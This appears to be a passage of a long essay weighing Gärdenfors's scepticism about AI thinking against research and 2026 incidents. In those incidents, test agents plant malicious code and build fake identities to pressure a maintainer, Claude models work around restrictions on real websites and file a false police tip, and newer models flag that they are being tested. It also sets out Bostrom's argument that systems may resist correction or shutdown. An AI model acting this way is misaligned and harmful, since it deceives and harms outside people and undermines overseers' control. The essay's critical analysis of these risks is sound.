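Gärdenfors was sceptical about thinking machines long before ChatGPT. In 2002 he published a newspaper article called "The brain is not a computer", according to Lund University's list of his publications. In 2014 he wrote another against the Turing test, which a machine passes if people can't tell its written conversation from a human's. But he has spent years helping to design robots. In 2018, for instance, he and three colleagues at Lund described a memory system for what they called "a conscious robot".

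One of his robotics papers, "A grounding framework" (2009), bears directly on his later argument. He wrote it with Mary-Anne Williams, two others and John McCarthy, who had named artificial intelligence in the 1950s and invented Lisp. Grounding is the connection between a representation inside a system and the thing it stands for. A robot with a symbol for "ball" must be able to pick out balls with its camera and keep track of one that rolls behind a chair. The paper proposes a way to analyse how well a system does this and to compare it with others.

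Gärdenfors bases his argument in *Kan AI tänka?* (2024) on the body. He writes that the brain is a servant of the body's interests, not the boss, an idea Bergström found worth considering. He argues that animals think in order to meet their needs. Because a chatbot has no needs, it has no intention behind its sentences and nothing at stake in whether they are true.

Children learn what causes what by falling over, stacking blocks and throwing things. Because they have intentions of their own, they can also recognise other people's. In Gärdenfors's example, a two-year-old understands why one person is waving and another is swatting a fly, while an AI system registers only two hand movements. If understanding grows in this way, each ability depends on the ones before it, and a developer can't give an AI system the missing abilities by training it on more text.

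He expects the lack to show in unfamiliar situations. A pilot facing a new problem can often deal with it by judgement and experience. AI can read mammograms very precisely, but he wants a human to supervise it in case an image is unlike anything in its training data. In *Why AI won't take over the world*, Gärdenfors (2024) cites the psychologist William Stern, who defined intelligence as a general ability to consciously adapt one's thinking to new requirements. By that definition, he argues, AI's intelligence is limited because it cannot handle cases outside its training domain. He is not impressed by high scores on IQ tests, because the tests follow a limited range of patterns that a program can learn. He would rather talk about *förnuft* (reason or good sense).

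### How firm is the no?

Gärdenfors's "short answer" in the university's article was no. He is more guarded in his book. According to Bergström, he says the question in the book's title has no definite answer, because it depends on what one means by thinking. He finds no decisive argument that AI could or could not reach humans' general competence.

These statements are mostly compatible, since the short answer was only that AI does not think as humans do, but they conflict over consciousness. Lund University's writer, paraphrasing him, says flatly that a computer has no consciousness or intention. In the book, Gärdenfors concedes that nobody knows how consciousness arises, so we don't know how to tell whether an AI has it. The book is the better guide to his view, because he wrote it himself and had room to qualify his claims.

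The firmness comes from Gärdenfors as well as the university. In his 2024 essay, he wrote that we cannot build machines with intentions and will because we know too little about how these arise in humans. This is a poor argument. Developers of language models trained large networks, and the abilities to translate and write verse appeared without the developers first working out how people do either. Knowing little about intentions is a reason to be unsure whether a machine has them, which is the position he takes on consciousness in the book.

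Bergström, also a philosopher, thinks the book's account of consciousness is confused. Gärdenfors describes consciousness both as something that gives us experiences and as something made up of them. Bergström asks whether, if consciousness simply is our experiences, we have a new consciousness every time they change. He also asks how Gärdenfors knows that consciousness can affect matter, which many researchers doubt. The first complaint seems to be mostly about wording, and Gärdenfors could answer it by saying that to be conscious is to have experiences.

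Another of Bergström's objections matters more for AI. Gärdenfors suggests that experiences evolved partly because a creature that has them and is aware of them can understand what others are experiencing, which helps it live in a group. Bergström replies that bees and ants live in groups without experiences, as far as we know. One could answer that insects follow fairly fixed routines and don't need to work out what their nestmates intend. But that would show only that flexible cooperation requires some way of representing other minds, not that representing them requires experiences. If it doesn't, a machine without experiences might still understand people. Gärdenfors seems not to have answered the review in print.

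The neuroscientist Anil Seth holds a view close to Gärdenfors's. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth (2026) argues that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation, but grants that AI is arguably already intelligent in at least some ways. By July he was going further, telling the Polish weekly *Polityka* in an interview that current models are undoubtedly intelligent but probably understand nothing (Rotkiewicz, 2026, *Halucynuję, więc jestem*).

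Others think it is too early for a verdict. Overgaard and Kirkeby-Hinrup (2024) argue in *A clarification of the conditions under which Large language Models could be conscious* that scientists disagree so widely about consciousness that any definite answer about language models would be contentious. The neuroscientist Steve Fleming regards both "of course AI is not conscious" and "your AI is probably already conscious" as dubious in *Unconscious by default?* (2026). Gärdenfors seems right to be cautious in his book, and the university's flat denial seems overconfident.

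Thinking may not require consciousness in any case. In *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, the writer Andy Masley (2026) argues that human thinking mostly does not depend on consciousness, and that where it does, it depends only on information being available to many parts of the mind at once. Masley thinks current AI models can reproduce that. People already say that a forklift lifts things, although only living creatures used to do so.

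Masley does not claim that AI has a mind like ours, so he and Gärdenfors could agree that AI does not think as humans do, but they differ over what follows from this. Masley worries that people who deny that AI "really" thinks go on to conclude that it will never discover anything new or handle a case it hasn't seen. Gärdenfors drew very similar conclusions in 2024, and they are easier to check than claims about consciousness.

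### Do concepts need a body?

If concepts have to grow out of bodily experience, a language model trained only on text should have a poor grasp of the moon, which it has never seen. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* by giving models descriptions, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and asking for the word each described. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 got about 80% right after one worked example and 89% after 24.

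Xu and colleagues tested whether the model was simply matching descriptions to words by including a false example, which paired the description they were about to ask for with a random word or string of letters. When this was the only example, the model copied the false label. As they added correct examples for other concepts, it increasingly gave the right word, even with the false label still there. It seems to have identified the concept by its relation to others.

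The researchers also compared distances between the model's concepts with people's judgements. For pairs of words, the correlation with human ratings of similarity was 0.78, against 0.46 for FastText, an older way of turning words into numbers. In another test, people had looked at pictures of three objects and chosen the odd one out. The model's distances gave the same choice 52% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. This result is modest, though people do not always agree with each other on such choices either.

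These findings are awkward for Gärdenfors because of his own theory of concepts. If concepts are regions in a space where nearness stands for similarity, then a model that gets the distances roughly right has a good part of what he says a concept is. The model has no body, but it learned from text written by people who had seen the moon and burnt their tongues. So a body may have been necessary for the concepts to arise, but it does not seem necessary for acquiring much of their structure afterwards. It is less clear how far this applies to skills that people rarely put into words, such as how hard to strike a flint.

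### Causes and other minds

Gärdenfors's claim that two-year-olds understand cause and effect while AI does not was already doubtful when he made it. In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023), Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs such as altitude and temperature and asked which affects the other. It was right 97% of the time, though this overstates its ability because some of the pairs were in its training data. But it also correctly answered 92% of a set of "what if" questions, which require more than remembering which thing causes which.

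A sceptic can reply that the model was repeating what people had written about causes, whereas a child discovers them by acting. That was a fair description of chatbots in 2023, but it fits today's programming agents less well. When a program fails, an agent works back from the failure to a possible cause, as the tracker does from the hoofprint. It then tests its guess by changing the code and running the program again.

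On Gärdenfors's own scales, AI is better at the abilities that came late in human evolution than at those that came early. It does well at reasoning from effects to causes in software, and at explaining concepts and telling stories, which are the last two forms of teaching in his account. It does much worse at early abilities such as handling objects and showing someone how to handle them. Crows can bend wire to reach food, which a chatbot still can't do. The later abilities grew out of the earlier ones in human evolution, but the history of one lineage isn't enough to show that every thinker has to acquire them in that order.

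Some of Gärdenfors's remarks about social understanding have held up better than others. In 2024 he singled out sarcasm and irony as especially hard for AI. That same year, Strachan and colleagues published *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, in which GPT-4 recognised irony better than the human participants did. It also matched or beat them on hints and false beliefs, but did badly at spotting when someone had accidentally said something tactless. Further tests suggested that GPT-4 could work out what the speaker didn't know but tended not to give a definite answer. Gärdenfors also objected that language models could not see the person they were talking to or hear a tone of voice, but several chatbots now accept speech and live video.

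Passing a written test does not show that an AI can get on with people, and tests made for humans can mislead when given to machines. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains why she thinks AI does not reason as humans do, and how researchers could measure it better. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, who has long studied how children learn about causes, also still sees a gap between children and machines, as the title of her *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (2026) shows. Like them, Gärdenfors thinks that human and machine minds differ, but he was wrong to say that AI lacked causal and social reasoning altogether.

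### Beyond the training data

In 2024 Gärdenfors called AI systems backward-looking, because they work only with the material they were trained on. A later mathematical proof is a hard case for this view. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's AI, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, in *Lean verification of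 the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, also confirmed it with computer checks, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Claude can't have copied the proof, because none existed, though mathematicians had been trying to find one for more than 160 years. The proof refutes the claim that AI can't go beyond what people have already worked out, but it is not evidence of a machine working alone, because Alpöge guided Claude.

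Part of the explanation is that developers no longer train models only on existing text. They also have models attempt many problems and reinforce whatever led to correct answers, so the models learn from their own attempts too. Gärdenfors's description fits training on text much better than training on problems.

A narrower version of his claim still holds. Mathematics is unusually well suited to this sort of training, because a computer can check an answer and a failed attempt does little harm. The pilot in Gärdenfors's example has one attempt, perhaps a few minutes and no way to check the answer first. A radiologist looking at a very unusual mammogram may not learn for months whether she was right. Success with the Riemann hypothesis is weak evidence of how well an AI would do in either situation, and his advice to keep a human in charge there is still reasonable.

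## His view of the risks of AI, and the dispute over superintelligence

Gärdenfors wants people to supervise AI because he expects it to fail in unfamiliar situations. Nick Bostrom, Max Tegmark and Olle Häggström worry more about superintelligence, by which they mean AI that is far better than humans at almost every intellectual task. They think it could end up beyond human control. Bostrom is a philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) made this worry widely known, and Tegmark is a physicist at MIT.

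According to Bergström, Gärdenfors replies in *Kan AI tänka?* that nobody in the field has a clear idea of how to build a superintelligent program or how to recognise one. In Lund University's article on the book, he also argues that AI systems depend entirely on people and could not carry on by themselves if people switched them off or refused to cooperate with them.

His first point does not show that superintelligence is far off. Language models learned to translate without anyone planning how they would do it, so superintelligence might also be built without a clear plan. And if nobody knows how to recognise a superintelligent program, people might not notice when they have built one.

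### The danger from people

Gärdenfors thinks "we should be afraid of how AI is used", not of AI itself. If AI ever takes over, he writes, it will be because people are "too stupid", not because machines have become too intelligent. He means that people let machines choose for them. This doesn't take an advanced system. YouTube, for example, picks each video based on what a viewer has watched, and its choices become more and more spectacular.

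He also worries about biased data. When the image generator DALL·E drew "a human" for Lund University's article, the result was a white man in his thirties with symmetrical features. Gärdenfors wants people to use common sense to correct what AI has learned. That works for a single picture but is harder when a system sorts thousands of job applications, because each decision may look reasonable and the bias shows up only in the totals. He also says that people are too uncritical of machines, which makes it doubtful that they can supervise them well.

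Gärdenfors points out that electricity put the people who lit gas lamps out of work, but there are now more electricians than there ever were lamplighters. The comparison depends on his view that AI will remain narrow, because artificial general intelligence, unlike electricity, would be able to do many of the new jobs it created. Häggström had once expected manual jobs to go first, but by September 2023 he thought a plumber or carpenter was probably safer than a lawyer or copywriter. He wrote this in *Händelseutvecklingen 2021–2023* ("Developments 2021–2023"), an afterword to his book *Tänkande maskiner* ("Thinking machines").

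### The danger from the system itself

Bostrom argues that a system that is good at achieving goals could have almost any goal, and that very different goals call for some of the same steps. A system trying to cure a disease and one trying to make paperclips would both do better with more money and computing power, and neither could finish if someone switched it off. A capable system with a slightly wrong goal might therefore resist correction, even without being conscious or wishing anyone harm.

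Häggström adds a reason to expect that people will build such a system carelessly. He argues in his afterword that competition to be first pushes AI companies to neglect safety, and that this pressure can affect even companies founded with safety in mind. He thought the results of AI could range from almost unlimited good to human extinction. He had also become more confident that larger neural networks could lead to AI that develops technology without human help.

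The three do not all agree on what to do. Tegmark's organisation, the Future of Life Institute, published a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. In his working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom compares developing it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, which implies that waiting too long would also lead to deaths.

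Much of what Gärdenfors says about machines does not address Bostrom's argument, because a system could lack a body, feelings and common sense and still be very good at achieving its goals. But the argument describes an agent that pursues its goals ideally, and it is an open question how closely models trained on human text resemble such an agent. Several incidents in 2026 provide evidence on this question.

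### What happened in the 2026 tests

In July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity test began acting against real people and organisations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body running the test, noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). It then discovered that agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models had tried to insert malicious code into an open-source software project and had created fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). AISI says no harm resulted.

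Gärdenfors could fairly point to the role people played. AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and disabled some of their safety filters to see what they could do. Human error also played a part in a separate case that Anthropic disclosed that month. Some of its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during testing, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

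But nobody had asked the agents to attack an outside project. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, an October post on AISI's *Blog*, examined why Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had attacked one. When the researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often. Yet when they asked it separately, it often answered that attacking would be harmful.

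Gärdenfors could reply that he would expect this of a system that has nothing at stake in the sentences it produces. That may be right, but it supports Bostrom's side on the main question, because a system can then do harm without the kind of understanding Gärdenfors has in mind. The incident is much weaker evidence for the rest of Bostrom's argument, because the model was pursuing a task in a test, and an attack on one software project is very different from an attempt to gain lasting power. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use.

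*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) described further cases, in which Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had run into a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension supports Gärdenfors's belief that people can still intervene. The incidents also show that a model can cause trouble during fairly ordinary work, with no malicious user.

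Other evidence is more favourable to the models. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. They found no confirmed sabotage, though two Claude models often refused to take part in some of the research. An open refusal is much less worrying than sabotage, since the user knows about it and can give the work to someone else.

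### Can people still switch it off?

Anthropic said its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that a model's goals conflict with what people want. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, thought this was probably right as of July 2026, mainly because the models were not capable enough (*Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, October 2026). It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or to the way it had trained the models to behave.

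METR's judgement about the summer of 2026 is consistent with Gärdenfors's view that AI was in no position to take over. But it gives little support to his more general claim that AI will remain dependent on people. If the risk is low because models have limited ability, it will rise as they improve, unless the safeguards improve too.

A switch is also useful only if someone knows when to use it. AISI learned about its agents' behaviour from the data they were sending out. In one of Anthropic's cases, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites...* (both October 2026). The delay did little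 damage because the tip ended up as spam, but a more capable model could do much more in two months.

Some models can't be turned off with a single switch. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, anyone with enough computing power can run a copy, and the company can't recall it. People may also be unwilling to shut down a system that a hospital or power grid has come to depend on. Gärdenfors's own worry about handing decisions to machines applies here, because the more decisions people hand over, the harder it is for them to refuse to cooperate.

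### Does "use" cover accidents?

AISI said its incident showed that harm does not require deliberate misuse. It warned that agents in research settings can also "take unintended action beyond their authorized scope", according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). If Gärdenfors means that AI is dangerous only when someone uses it for a bad purpose, the incident is a counterexample.

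He probably means something broader, since he also mentions irresponsible use. That could include leaving an agent connected to the internet, or training a powerful system without knowing what goals it has learned. But then Bostrom and Häggström could accept his claim, because the catastrophe they fear would begin with people building and running a system they did not understand. The broader claim is more plausible, but it gives no reason to think superintelligence is less dangerous than misuse.

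### A robot that learns what its user wants

Gärdenfors has also worked on how to make machines do what people want. He co-wrote *The altruistic robot: Do what I want, not just what I say* (Billingsley, Billingsley and colleagues, 2017), which describes a robot for settings where nobody can spell out every instruction in advance.

The robot treats instructions and rewards as evidence of a utility function, a scale of how much its user values different outcomes. It also considers when and in what circumstances each request is made, and can then act before the user asks. If a woman asks for coffee whenever she sits down at her desk in the morning, for example, the robot could learn to have a cup ready. If it has also learned that the time of day matters, it won't bring her one when she sits there at midnight. Billingsley and colleagues tested two learning methods for this and found them useful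 in guiding the robot's actions.

But people do not always want what they ask for. Gärdenfors uses YouTube as an example of machines steamrollering people. YouTube also learns from people's past behaviour and offers them something before they ask. A viewer who clicks on one spectacular video after another may wish she had gone to bed. An altruistic robot would have to distinguish her habits from what she would choose on reflection, and it can't do that from the timing of her requests alone.

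In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and Ho (2023) showed that a machine that infers people's values from their behaviour can get those values systematically wrong if it ignores the concepts people are using. For example, someone might take the long way home because she hasn't noticed a shortcut. A machine that assumes she knows about the shortcut will infer that she likes long walks. Rane and colleagues propose inferring a person's concepts and values together, and their experiments suggest that people do this when they interpret each other's actions.

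### Measuring alignment

Gärdenfors has applied his theory of concepts to value alignment. In *How to measure value alignment in AI* (2024), he and the philosopher Martin Peterson propose two measures of how well an AI system's values agree with those of humans. They represent values and norms as regions of a conceptual space. Unlike the method used in the 2017 robot, theirs does not need a number for how good each outcome is.

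The approach builds on a 2017 book about the ethics of technology, in which Peterson suggested five principles, concerning costs and benefits, precaution, sustainability, autonomy and fairness. Each has typical cases, which serve as prototypes. To make a map, researchers ask people how morally similar various cases are, then place the more similar ones closer together. A new case falls under the principle whose prototype is nearest. Researchers can put the same questions to an AI system and compare its map with the one based on people's answers.

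A simplified example illustrates such a comparison, using invented numbers and not Peterson and Gärdenfors's own formulas. If the prototype for weighing costs against benefits is at 0 on a line and the prototype for precaution is at 10, cases below 5 call for weighing costs and benefits, and cases above 5 call for precaution.

| Case | People | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resurfacing a road | 1 | 3 | 1 |
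| Approving a new pesticide | 5.5 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Testing an untried reactor | 9 | 7 | 9 |

One measure of alignment is the average distance between a system's answers and people's. System A is 2 units away every time, so its average is 2. System B is 1 unit away on the pesticide and matches people's answers in the other two cases, so its average is (0 + 1 + 0)/3, or about 0.33. By this measure, B is much better aligned. Another measure is how often a system applies the same principle as people do. A does so in all three cases, but B does so in only two, because it would approve the pesticide by weighing costs and benefits where people would insist on precaution. A small difference near a border can matter more than a large one elsewhere, so a single score could be misleading.

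The method assumes that people share a moral space. The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette objected that one person might compare cases by their risk of catastrophe and another by their fairness, in which case averaging their answers would make little sense. In a later test, nearly 400 engineering students at Texas A&M University compared ten cases, two for each of Peterson's principles. The averages were very stable, with a reliability of 0.99 out of 1, and the two cases for each principle ended up close together.

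This is good evidence that the group's average has a real structure, but not that individuals agree, because averages over many people are stable even when the people differ a good deal. With random groups of about 20 students, reliability was still between 0.86 and 0.88. By the standard formula for reliability, this implies that any two students' ratings correlated at only about 0.2 to 0.3. All the students were taking the same course at the same university. An AI system that matched their average could disagree with many of them, and even more with people elsewhere.

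As with other conceptual spaces, collecting the ratings is slow, because ten cases make 45 pairs to rate. *Cheaper Spaces* suggests approximating human judgements of similarity with ready-made spaces that computers build from patterns in text. This would save a great deal of work, but it is risky for measuring alignment. A language model might match such a space only because both had picked up the same mistakes from text.

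The biggest gap is between how a system judges and how it acts. Claude Mythos 5 often gave the right answer about whether an attack would be harmful, and it attacked anyway. A measure based on how a system compares moral cases could give such a model a high score. Researchers could use the same geometry to compare what a system does with what people think it should do, but they would need to observe the system in realistic situations where it did not suspect it was being tested.

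This work fits poorly with the view that AI is dangerous only through misuse, because an AI system's values are worth measuring only if it might act on the wrong ones even when its user means well. It fits much better with the broader view, on which responsible use includes finding out what a system has learned before letting it act. Häggström wants that too, but he and Gärdenfors still disagree about how much harm a system could do if people get this wrong.
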